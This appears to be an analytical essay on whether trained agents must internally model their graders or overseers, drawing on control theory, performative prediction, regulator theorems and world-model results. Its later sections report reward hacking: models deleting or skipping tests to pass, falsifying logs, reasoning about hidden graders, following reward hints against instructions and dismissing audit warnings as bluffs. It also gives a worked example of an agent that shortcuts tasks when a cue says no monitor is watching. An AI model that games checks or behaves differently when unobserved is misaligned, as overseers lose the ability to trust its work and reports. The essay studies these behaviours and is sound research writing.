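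Such a distortion can add a constant and N different frequencies, each with its own size and timing, which gives 2N + 1 numbers that can vary independently. To produce all these signals, the regulator and exosystem together need at least 2N + 1 state variables. Since N has no upper limit, no regulator with smooth rules and a finite number of variables can handle all the distortions, even if they are arbitrarily small. The same problem arises with the grader that has diminishing returns. If its square root changed to a power of 0.49, the required amount of detail would contain infinitely many frequencies.

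Exact regulation is still possible if the designer gives up robustness. The 2022 review describes a general internal model that needs only about twice as many variables as the exosystem. However, the model's output depends on a function that mathematicians know exists but can't in general write down.

Bin and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for approximate regulation when a nonlinear plant is uncertain. An internal model still helps with this. If the exosystem repeats with a known period and the loop settles into motion with the same period, a regulator with oscillators at chosen multiples of the corresponding frequency removes those multiples from the final error, even after small nonlinear changes. Other frequencies may remain. Byrnes and Isidori's regulator can bring the final error below any chosen bound if its gain is high enough, and the error goes to exactly zero if the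 plant returns quickly enough to its long-run motion.

An adaptive regulator adjusts its internal model as it runs. In *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation*, Bin and Marconi (2018) assume only that the required output belongs to some class of signals. Their regulator finds the best match in that class by least squares, the standard method of fitting a curve to data. *Adaptive Observers as Nonlinear Internal Models* covers the case where the required output depends on unknown constants.

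An agent of this kind could learn how often its overseer's strictness rises and falls, which is more specific than anything an integrator contains. But these papers prove only that adaptive designs work. They don't prove that every regulator with a small error must be adaptive, because high gain can also make the error small, as it did for the air-conditioned room.

In the linear case, the designer can build the model first. In some nonlinear designs, however, the output that the model must generate depends on the part of the regulator that stabilises the loop, so the designer has to choose both together. The 2022 review calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. What an agent must copy may then depend on how the agent itself works, in which case knowing the evaluator would not be enough to predict it.

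### Evaluators without a fixed rule

A person may give the same report different scores on different days. Suppose w varies at random from report to report with a standard deviation of 10, and c is 1. An agent that always includes the right amount of detail has errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent instead corrects by half of each error, the standard deviation rises to 11.5, because the agent is responding to random variation that won't recur. Correcting by only a tenth reduces this to 10.3. No agent can bring the error to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, as with the grader that sometimes failed to change its standard.

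Strategic overseers are a different problem because they choose their behaviour with the agent's behaviour in mind. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes theories that assume people respond smoothly to a model from theories in which people have their own goals. Someone with goals may change behaviour abruptly when a different choice serves those goals better.

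For example, suppose an agent has time to check either the figures or the sources in each report, and an overseer inspects one of the two. If the agent follows a pattern, an overseer who works it out can always inspect the part it neglected. The agent can likewise exploit any pattern in the overseer's inspections by checking the part due to be inspected. Each side can protect itself only by choosing at random, and the agent then fails half of its inspections, even if it has a perfectly accurate model of the overseer, in which each part has an even chance of inspection.

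### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning has its own theory of targets that respond to the learner. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence their own outcomes. For instance, a bank that predicts that a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Organisations usually respond to such shifts by retraining their models on new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the result as a cycle in which the learner optimises a model and deploying the model then changes the data.

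Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals that coincide when predictions don't affect the data. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data it produces.

"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin, shown here with numbers filled in. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The learner chooses θ and predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The real chance is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X, so a larger θ makes the coin more biased. Each round of retraining sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2 times its previous value. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is ⅓. The average squared error is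 0.188 at the stable value and 0.183 at the optimal one, where the predicted chance is further from the real chance but the coin is more biased and so easier to predict.

Retraining finds the stable point without any information about how predictions affect the coin, just as the agent reached its target score without knowing c. To find the optimum, however, the learner must account for how the coin responds.

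Similarly, a training loop that repeatedly adapts to its current reward model can settle without representing how the reward model will react, but a loop searching for the highest score after all the reactions needs some information about them. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) cites several studies that extend performative prediction to reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy can change the rewards.

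An evaluator's response to the agent is a better reason to expect a model of the evaluator than the internal model principle provides, but it doesn't show that the model is in the policy. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse methods that seek the optimum by deploying slightly altered models and measuring what changes. In such a method, the learning procedure estimates the reaction, and the deployed model need not contain that estimate.

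Lee and Zrnic also separate the learner's influence from outside change, much as c and w do in the grader example. In their framework, a share α of the data comes from a source that the learner can't affect, and the rest responds to the learner's model. In the coin example, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. If half of the data came from outside, each round would reduce it to a tenth.

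Repeated retraining provably works if the reaction is weak enough, and the larger the outside source's share, the stronger the reaction can be. The total extra loss, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most a constant times the sum of how far the learner started from the stable point and how far that point has moved since. If the outside source hardly changes, this extra loss stays bounded, so the lasting difficulty, as with the grader, comes from changes the learner doesn't cause.

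Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never converge if any of three conditions fails: a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data, the loss is smooth, and the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when reactions are strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. The paper still proves a stability guarantee for learners with low regret, meaning that over time they do nearly as well as the best fixed choice. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data respond, so it holds even if the evaluator's reaction follows no rule that a learner could copy.

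### Controlling the measurement

A regulator can also bring its error to zero by affecting the measurement. If a heater stands next to the thermostat's thermometer, the thermometer can read the target 20 °C while the rest of the room is cold. The error is then zero, and the heater needs no representation of the thermometer to have this effect.

The same can happen with a score. Suppose a unit of detail earns one point and a unit of flattery earns three, although flattery doesn't improve the report. The score is a + 3m + 20, where a is the amount of detail and m is the amount of flattery, and the target is again 100. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each amount in proportion to its effect on the score. If both amounts start at zero, it ends with 8 units of detail and 24 of flattery, so flattery adds 72 of the 80 extra points. The updating procedure needs only an estimate of how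 much each change affects the score.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of *reward tampering*. Wireheading is rewriting the reward function's code. Feedback tampering is influencing the people whose judgements train the reward function. Input tampering is manipulating the information the reward function receives.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a test for when an agent could have an incentive to tamper. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it could directly affect. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to its reward. The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

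An agent has no incentive to influence the contents of a fixed test suite that it can't alter, though it could still have an incentive to affect what the suite receives. If developers refit a reward model to the agent's answers, those answers can affect later rewards through the new reward model. An agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode has no incentive to use this influence if the refitting happens after that episode ends.

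The exosystem assumption also means that the agent cannot affect the evaluator. If an agent can influence its evaluator's standards, this assumption fails, so the linear theorem does not show that the agent must contain a copy of the evaluator's signals.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a simulated agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function's settings itself. An agent that maximises its observed reward changes them so that rocks and diamonds each earn a point, then collects both. This analysis assumes that the agent pursues reward. Turner's argument that training need not produce such an agent still applies.

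One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its present reward function, so that changing the function later gains it nothing directly. If the agent also considers how a changed function would alter its future behaviour, it avoids the user, because a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid correction and ends up collecting diamonds. The remedy requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

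Everitt and colleagues' other remedy requires the agent to model its evaluator. In one version, the agent treats the user's actions as evidence of what the user wants, and its designers must specify how the two are related. In another, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. To make this prediction, it has to learn how the user revises the reward function. These agents contain a model of their evaluator because their designers chose a method that needs one to remove the incentive to manipulate the user's feedback.

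## What do other theorems require an agent to know about its evaluator?

Several theorems show what an agent must know given how well it performs, without assuming that it holds an error at zero. The oldest is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Later ones cover agents that can pursue many goals, or that keep performing well after their environment changes. Nearly all concern knowledge of the world, so they apply to an evaluator only when it is part of that world.

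### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby consider a system in some state S and a regulator that takes an action R. Together these determine an outcome Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as small as possible.

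Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so its action R is a function of the state S. If a regulator's actions in one state sometimes led to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. Every action an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and always taking one of those actions does equally well. Conant and Ashby call the resulting function from states to actions a model. They accept that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but only by varying their actions unnecessarily.

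The proof allows the function to be constant. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and does not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. An outcome can also have low entropy and still be bad. An agent that hands in a blank page every day and always scores zero is an optimal regulator, because the outcome never varies. It is also a "model" of the grader, because doing the same thing in every state of the grader is still a function of that state.

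Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S, so a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. If the regulator receives only data from which it could work out S, the theorem shows that it behaves as though it had worked out S, but not that it does. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that involve chance, but it still doesn't show that the regulator works out S.

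### When limited memory forces a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem by splitting the regulator's information into two rounds. The regulator sees some data X, keeps a summary M, and then receives further information Y before it acts. He describes Y as determining which game the regulator will play.

Suppose an agent can infer from a reviewer's past comments the probability p that the reviewer is strict, but may keep only a short note. Later it learns that it will lose c points if it fully checks today's report. A strict reviewer deducts 10 points for an unchecked report and a lenient one deducts nothing, so the full check is worthwhile if 10p is greater than c. If c is always 5, the note needs to record only whether p is above one half. If c can be anything from 0 to 10, the note must record p itself. For example, when c is 6.5, the full check is worthwhile if p is 0.7 but not if p is 0.6.

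The general proof has the same structure. If two sets of data support the same belief about the system, the same decision is best for both in every game, so the smallest adequate summary doesn't distinguish them. If they support different beliefs, and the range of games is rich enough, the best decisions differ in some game, so the summary must distinguish them. The summaries therefore match the possible beliefs one to one. In Wentworth's terms, M is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over states of the system given the data.

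The result depends on optimal decisions, information that arrives in rounds, a wide range of later games, and a penalty for using memory. Without that penalty, the agent could copy all the reviewer's comments and interpret them once it knew c. A language model is in roughly this position during a conversation, because the earlier text stays in its context.

Training fits the repaired theorem better. The scored answers are X, the weights are M, and a new request is Y. The weights can't hold every scored answer word for word, and new requests vary widely, so there is some pressure to store a summary of what the evaluator rewards. But the summary needs only the information that some request will make relevant. If a grader prefers short answers, there may be no request for which it matters whether the grader dislikes reading or just counts words, and then the weights don't need to encode which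 is true. Trained policies also aren't optimal, and ordinary training doesn't minimise the information in the weights.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that the agent can achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite set of states and actions, and a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state on the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

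The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a *regret bound*, meaning that its performance falls short of the best possible by no more than a certain amount. For every goal of depth n or less, it has to satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P(success).

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time wherever the best policy would succeed 80% of the time.

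An observer can then recover the environment's probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses. Suppose the environment includes a reviewer who approves short reports with probability 0.7. The agent has to submit ten short reports, and its first action must commit it to either "at most r approvals" or "more than r approvals". It succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs.

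| r | Chance of at most r approvals | Chance of more than r approvals | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches from one alternative to the other between r = 6 and r = 7, so an observer can infer from its choices alone that the approval probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74. An agent with δ = 0.5 could choose either alternative at r = 6 and r = 7, but not at r = 5 or r = 8, so an observer learns less from its choices.

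Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound applies to an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 901. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue very long goals. This conclusion may not hold for rare events. If an overseer audits one report in a thousand, the first agent's error could be nearly five times the true probability, so it might encode nothing useful about audits.

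The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. It needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If the reviewer approves short reports 70% of the time and long ones 40% of the time, the agent writes short reports. It would do the same if the figures were 90% and 10%.

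This exemption matters for language models because training on single scored answers is a one-step problem if a whole answer counts as one action. Choosing well for every request still requires a lot of information about which answers score best, but not about how likely any answer is to win approval.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they satisfied no useful regret bound. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

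The theorem is about information in the policy. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan, or what the agent "knows" in a deeper sense. Even a lookup table would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could extract the same probabilities from it.

### Chance, hidden states and average performance

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random and sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes both assumptions, but for agents that act at random it requires δ to be below ½. This is because an agent that flipped a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

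The same paper shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the agent must choose between trying for three approvals in a row and trying for one rejection on its first attempt. With an approval probability of 0.7, the chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so an optimal agent chooses the three approvals. If it needs four in a row, the chance falls to 0.24, so it chooses the rejection. We can infer from these two choices that the approval probability is between 0.68 and 0.73. For agents that don't act at random, goals of this kind give an estimate whose error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original bound.

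Surprisingly, even an agent that can't distinguish any states must know how the world works. Its goals refer to the real states, so it has to judge which alternative is more likely even though it will never see the outcome. If its goals refer only to what it observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result therefore covers an agent that never sees its scores only if its goals refer to the scores themselves.

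Nayebi assumes only that the agent performs well on average. He reduces prediction to bets on whether an event will happen after certain actions. An agent with a small average shortfall must usually choose the right side of bets that aren't close to even. These choices alone don't reveal the probabilities, because an optimal agent bets the same way whether the chance of approval is 60% or 90%. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between a bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the approval bet to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% lottery, it puts the chance of approval between those figures. In the earlier example, the varying cost of a full check revealed the agent's probabilities in the same way.

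### When the evaluator is part of the world

The environment in Richens and colleagues' theorem has no reward function. The agent receives its goals from outside, and the observer recovers only how actions change states. So if the evaluator is simply the function that scores the agent, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent contains any information about it.

The theorem can cover the evaluator when the evaluator's responses are among the states. If a coding agent is competent at many goals involving files and commands, the theorem implies that it has a model of how they behave, but not that it has a model of a hidden test suite that scores the program afterwards. If the agent can run the tests, and its goals include passing some of them, the theorem can also cover how the tests respond.

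Those goals must depend on the response in question. To recover how often the reviewer approves short reports, the observer used goals that counted approvals, some of which required the agent to bet on rejection. Training for approval gives the agent only one goal, to get as much approval as possible, and competence at that goal doesn't imply competence at the others. A general-purpose assistant is a better candidate, because a user can ask it whether a particular reviewer is likely to approve more than six reports out of ten. If it can act well on many such requests, its policy contains information about the reviewer.

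Unlike the internal model principle, these theorems still apply when the evaluator reacts to the agent. They cover a reviewer who gradually gets used to detail, provided her expectations are part of the state, and the recovered probabilities then include her reactions. But her way of reacting must stay fixed, and every state must remain reachable. If a company permanently replaces its grading criteria, one of these conditions fails.

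### Agents that adapt to changes in the environment

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the environment while its goal stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it remains optimal across a large enough set of such changes. A causal model includes what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together.

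Suppose reviewers in a company's legal team usually prefer long answers. This could be because working there changes their preferences, or because people who like long answers tend to join. If a manager moves a reviewer into the legal team, her preference changes under the first explanation but not under the second. An agent that chooses the right length after every such move must distinguish the two explanations.

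The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a randomly chosen reviewer prefers long answers with probability 0.7, and with probability q the experimenter intervenes to make the reviewer prefer short ones. The reviewer then prefers long answers with probability 0.7(1 − q), which falls below one half when q exceeds 2/7. If an agent that knows q switches to short answers at that value, an observer can calculate the original 0.7. The observer can recover the rest of the causal model by mixing interventions on other variables in similar ways. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

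Several assumptions limit what this implies about evaluators. The theorem assumes that the utility function, which scores the decisions, is known and fixed. The example therefore takes as given that an answer scores well if it matches the reviewer's preference, but the agent has to learn where that preference comes from. The theorem recovers only variables that influence the utility, and it requires that some change in the environment alter the best decision. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes a reviewer who reacts to earlier answers.

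So the theorem covers an evaluator to the extent that its standards depend on other things that can change. If a reviewer's preferences vary with her team, workload and training, an agent that adapts correctly to changes in all three must know how each affects her preferences. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. For example, an agent with many goals in an unchanging company needn't know why the legal team prefers long answers.

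### What a single fixed reward leaves open

Most of these results assume many goals or many changes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment when there is only one reward function. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and a policy that sees the state, has no memory and never acts at random. The observer knows the reward function and initially treats all possible ways that actions could change states as equally likely.

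A policy can take any of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because relabelling the actions turns an environment that suits one policy into one that suits another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, or exactly n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state.

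With 10 states and 2 actions, learning that a policy is optimal gives an observer 10 bits of information about the environment, whereas a full description of the environment takes 180 separate probabilities. The observer gains the same 10 bits even if the policy takes the same action in every state, and such a policy contains nothing that anyone would call a model of its world. The bits measure what an observer could infer from the policy's success, which may be much more than the policy represents.

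A fixed reward also leaves much about the evaluator undetermined. If an agent always writes short answers and always scores well, its evaluator might count words, stop reading after the first paragraph or deduct points for every mistake. Doubling all the scores would not change the best policy.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Richens and colleagues cite a result from this field that an observer can fully determine the reward only by knowing the optimal policy in several environments. If an agent performs optimally for the same evaluator in enough different environments, its behaviour reveals what the evaluator rewards. Defenders of the claim that agents must model their evaluators can use this result, but it doesn't show that the agent itself has such a model. A perfect chemistry exam script also reveals what the examiner rewards,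 and the student may have thought only about chemistry while writing it.

### Two evaluators

A small example with two evaluators shows when an agent must track its evaluator and when it needn't. One evaluator scores short answers 1 and long answers 0, and the other does the reverse.

| Situation | Best policy | Average score | What the agent must keep track of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evaluator that prefers short answers | Always short | 1 | Nothing |
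| Either evaluator, equally likely each time, with no cue | Anything | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Either evaluator, with a cue that is right 90% of the time | Follow the cue | 0.9 | One bit of input |
| A hidden evaluator that switches with probability 0.1 after each answer, with past scores visible | Repeat if rewarded, otherwise change | 0.9 | One bit of memory |

An agent with only one evaluator can get a perfect score with a constant policy, which contains no information about that evaluator. If there are two evaluators and no cue about which one is judging, the agent can't score above 0.5, even if it understands both completely.

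The cue changes this. It might be the word "briefly" in the request, which usually appears when the evaluator prefers short answers. An agent scores 0.9 if it follows the cue and 0.5 if it ignores it.

When the evaluator is hidden, the agent can work out which evaluator judged its last answer from the answer's length and score. The same evaluator will judge the next answer with probability 0.9, so the agent should repeat a length that scored 1 and change a length that scored 0. As with the two levers, it has to remember its last choice to do this. If it sees a score of 1 but can't tell whether the answer was short or long, its average score across the two situations is 0.5.

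Nayebi proves a general version of this. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, but one history gives a bet a chance of at least ½ + γ and the other gives it a chance of at most ½ − γ. If this happens in a share w of the cases tested, the agent's average shortfall, as a fraction of the best possible score, is at least

w × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

In the example, the chances that the next evaluator prefers short answers are 0.9 and 0.1, so γ is 0.4. If w is 1, the shortfall is at least 0.44, which lowers a possible 0.9 to 0.5. Nayebi also applies the theorem to hidden "regimes", which here are the two evaluators. An agent with a very small shortfall must remember which regime it is in whenever the right bet depends on it.

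An agent must distinguish two evaluators only where they call for different actions and its inputs give some indication of which is present. Nayebi states a similar limit for his results, which don't show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent may still represent far more than its score requires.

Which distinctions an agent must make also depends on the actions available to it. Suppose a medium-length answer scores 0.95 with both evaluators. The agent can ignore the cue and always write medium-length answers, because following the cue would score only 0.9.

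An agent with more options may also need to make finer distinctions. Suppose the request contains two independent cues about which evaluator will score the answer, each right 90% of the time. The cues agree on 82% of requests, and when they disagree, both evaluators are equally likely. Following either cue scores 0.9 on average, and combining them does no better, so the agent can ignore one. If the agent can also write a medium-length answer that scores 0.8 with both evaluators, the best policy is to write one whenever the cues disagree. This raises the average to 0.954, but the agent must now distinguish between requests where the evaluator is probably the first, probably the second, or equally likely to be either.

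The single bit in the original example may count as a representation of the evaluator, but it could equally mean "the user wants a short answer" or "the request contains the word 'briefly'". All three descriptions fit the agent's behaviour as long as the cue, the user's wishes and the evaluator's preference vary together. The theorems require the agent to distinguish the two cases the bit encodes, but they don't determine whether it treats the difference as a fact about its evaluator.

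The rule also applies when an evaluator is sometimes absent. Suppose a monitor watches half of an agent's tasks. Honest work always scores 0.8, while a shortcut scores 1 on unmonitored tasks and 0 on monitored ones. Without a cue, the shortcut averages 0.5, so the agent should always work honestly. If a cue shows with 90% accuracy whether the monitor is watching, the agent can raise its average to 0.85 by taking the shortcut whenever the cue suggests that the task is unmonitored. Training then rewards the agent for keeping track of the monitor. Developers can remove this incentive by removing the cue or by raising the score for honest work above 0.9.

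## Do models trained by reinforcement learning represent their graders?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes represent their graders. The evidence comes from their written reasoning and from activity inside the network. High scores alone are not enough evidence, because an agent can score well through habits that happen to suit its evaluator.

### Scoring well out of habit

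In an experiment from the early 2020s, researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end.

This evaluator checked only whether the agent reached the coin, and the agents had not learned to track even the coin. Running right had always earned the same reward as going for the coin, and an agent needs to distinguish two cases only when they call for different actions, as in the example of the two evaluators. The agents made the mistake far less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

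Language models can exploit a test suite in much the same way. Programmers can mark a test to be skipped, which excludes it from the count of failures. If the reward depends on that count, a model can earn the full reward by skipping every hard test. To do this, it needs only the rule "if a test keeps failing, skip it", which contains nothing about who reads the count or why.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model, describes a review of about 1.5 million training episodes, in some of which the model edited or deleted tests to pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that it began to guess them in other computer-use environments too. Neither finding shows whether the model was following a habit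 or predicting a grader's verdict.

Changing the grader is one way to test whether a model represents it. Suppose developers tell the model that skipped tests will now count as failures. A model that skips tests only out of habit will keep skipping them, whereas a model that acts on a prediction of the grader's verdict will stop.

### Metagaming during the training of o3

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, working notes that come before the answer, and these notes sometimes mention graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked these mentions in o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They compared snapshots of the model saved at different points during part of its reinforcement learning. This training aimed only to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training.

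The word *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. It can do this without knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guesses about the scoring may be wrong. Reasoning about a grader that the scenario fully describes doesn't count.

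In one of their test scenarios, the model records measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify the log. A late snapshot's output included the speculation that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". In another scenario, the model fills in a private survey about desired powers, then must send a copy to a safety board that can refuse them. Its output raised the possibility that a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions and penalise any changes.

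Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these evaluations in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included any alignment environments. The figure stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test, as judged by an automated monitor that read the chain of thought. Later training runs at OpenAI have also shown an increase.

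In the scenario with the log, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also didn't become significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when researchers asked it to. So it seems to have become more inclined to think about evaluation without getting much better at recognising it.

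The model's incentives also affected how much it talked about being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a quiz in which the model learns that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. In a second version, a score below the same threshold blocks deployment. The model talked about being evaluated substantially more as training went on, but only in the first version, although it was told in both that it was in an evaluation.

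The model's vocabulary changed as well. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, and by the end they mostly referred to some outside source of scoring or oversight. Finding them took a lot of manual reading, so a monitor that searched only for "grader" and "reward" would have missed some of the reasoning. Later snapshots were also more likely to search their surroundings for a grader that they assumed was there.

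### Mistaken graders

A model may be wrong about what its grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that correctly recognises that it is in an alignment evaluation, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the evaluation rewards following any instructions.

The findings in language models differ from what the control theorems describe. The theorems concern a copy of a signal, which has to be accurate, whereas a model's mistaken belief about its grader can persist as long as training never exposes the error. Such a belief can still be a representation of the evaluator if the model's behaviour depends on it.

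The o3 study gives only weak evidence of that dependence. In the scenario with the survey, reasoning about reward and oversight increased greatly, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The researchers found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. They say the chain of thought doesn't directly reveal why the model took the misaligned actions.

Researchers who worked on the study built a toy environment that tests the dependence more directly. The model has to output a number, and it receives a direct instruction that conflicts with a hint about how the environment assigns reward. The hint favours an odd number. The late snapshot followed the hint more often than either an early snapshot or the released o3, however the researchers phrased the instructions. Its choices also remained coherent when they renamed the field that mentioned reward, which counts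 against the idea that it follows any conspicuous hint.

When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language known to be very difficult to reason in, the late snapshot still decoded the hint by reasoning alone and then followed it. It sometimes did so even after being told that exploiting the hint would be misaligned.

Threats of inspection had a limited effect. The snapshot followed the hint less often when the researchers stated a high chance of an audit, but it sometimes followed it even when it was almost certain to be caught. When they told it that people would review its reasoning every time it exploited the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. A model that expected a penalty for being caught should have stopped, but this one had not yet been through safety training, so it had had little chance to learn to expect one.

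An important limit of the toy environment is that the hint is in the prompt. The experiment shows that training made the model more likely to act on information about reward, but it doesn't show that the model had learned anything about the graders that trained it. The researchers warn that the results may measure which interpretation of an ambiguous prompt the model prefers.

### After safety training

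OpenAI then gave o3 its safety training and released it. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures, the effect of this training on metagaming varied greatly between scenarios.

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming before safety training | In the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that can't be done, with a chance to claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A log of measurements, with a chance to falsify it | 54.9% | 2.7% |
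| A quiz in which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the scenario with the log, misaligned actions fell along with the metagaming, from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the reasons its developers intended, or just not to write down its thoughts about the grader. The study can't distinguish these explanations. In the quiz, misaligned actions rose with the metagaming, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

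Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that safety training might leave the habit in place because a model that already reasons about what an environment rewards can get through the training by reasoning the same way and revising its conclusion. That may be a smaller change than learning to reason from what is good for the user. They have also seen reasoning about reward increase when OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capability training.

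Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model recognized it was in deployment.

### Reading grader awareness from activations

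A model can represent its grader without writing about it, so the chain of thought may miss most of what matters. Researchers can instead examine the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes at each piece of text it reads or writes. Anthropic's researchers translate these with a *natural language autoencoder*. One part of this tool turns the activations at a single point in the text into a short English description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description.

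For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning. It translated the activations at fifty random points in each episode into text, and had another Claude model judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. About 5% of the episodes showed *grader awareness* even though neither the task nor the model's own text mentioned grading. This awareness appeared even in activations over ordinary code.

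A second classifier checked for *exploitative* awareness, in which the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the task's real objective. It detected this in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading.

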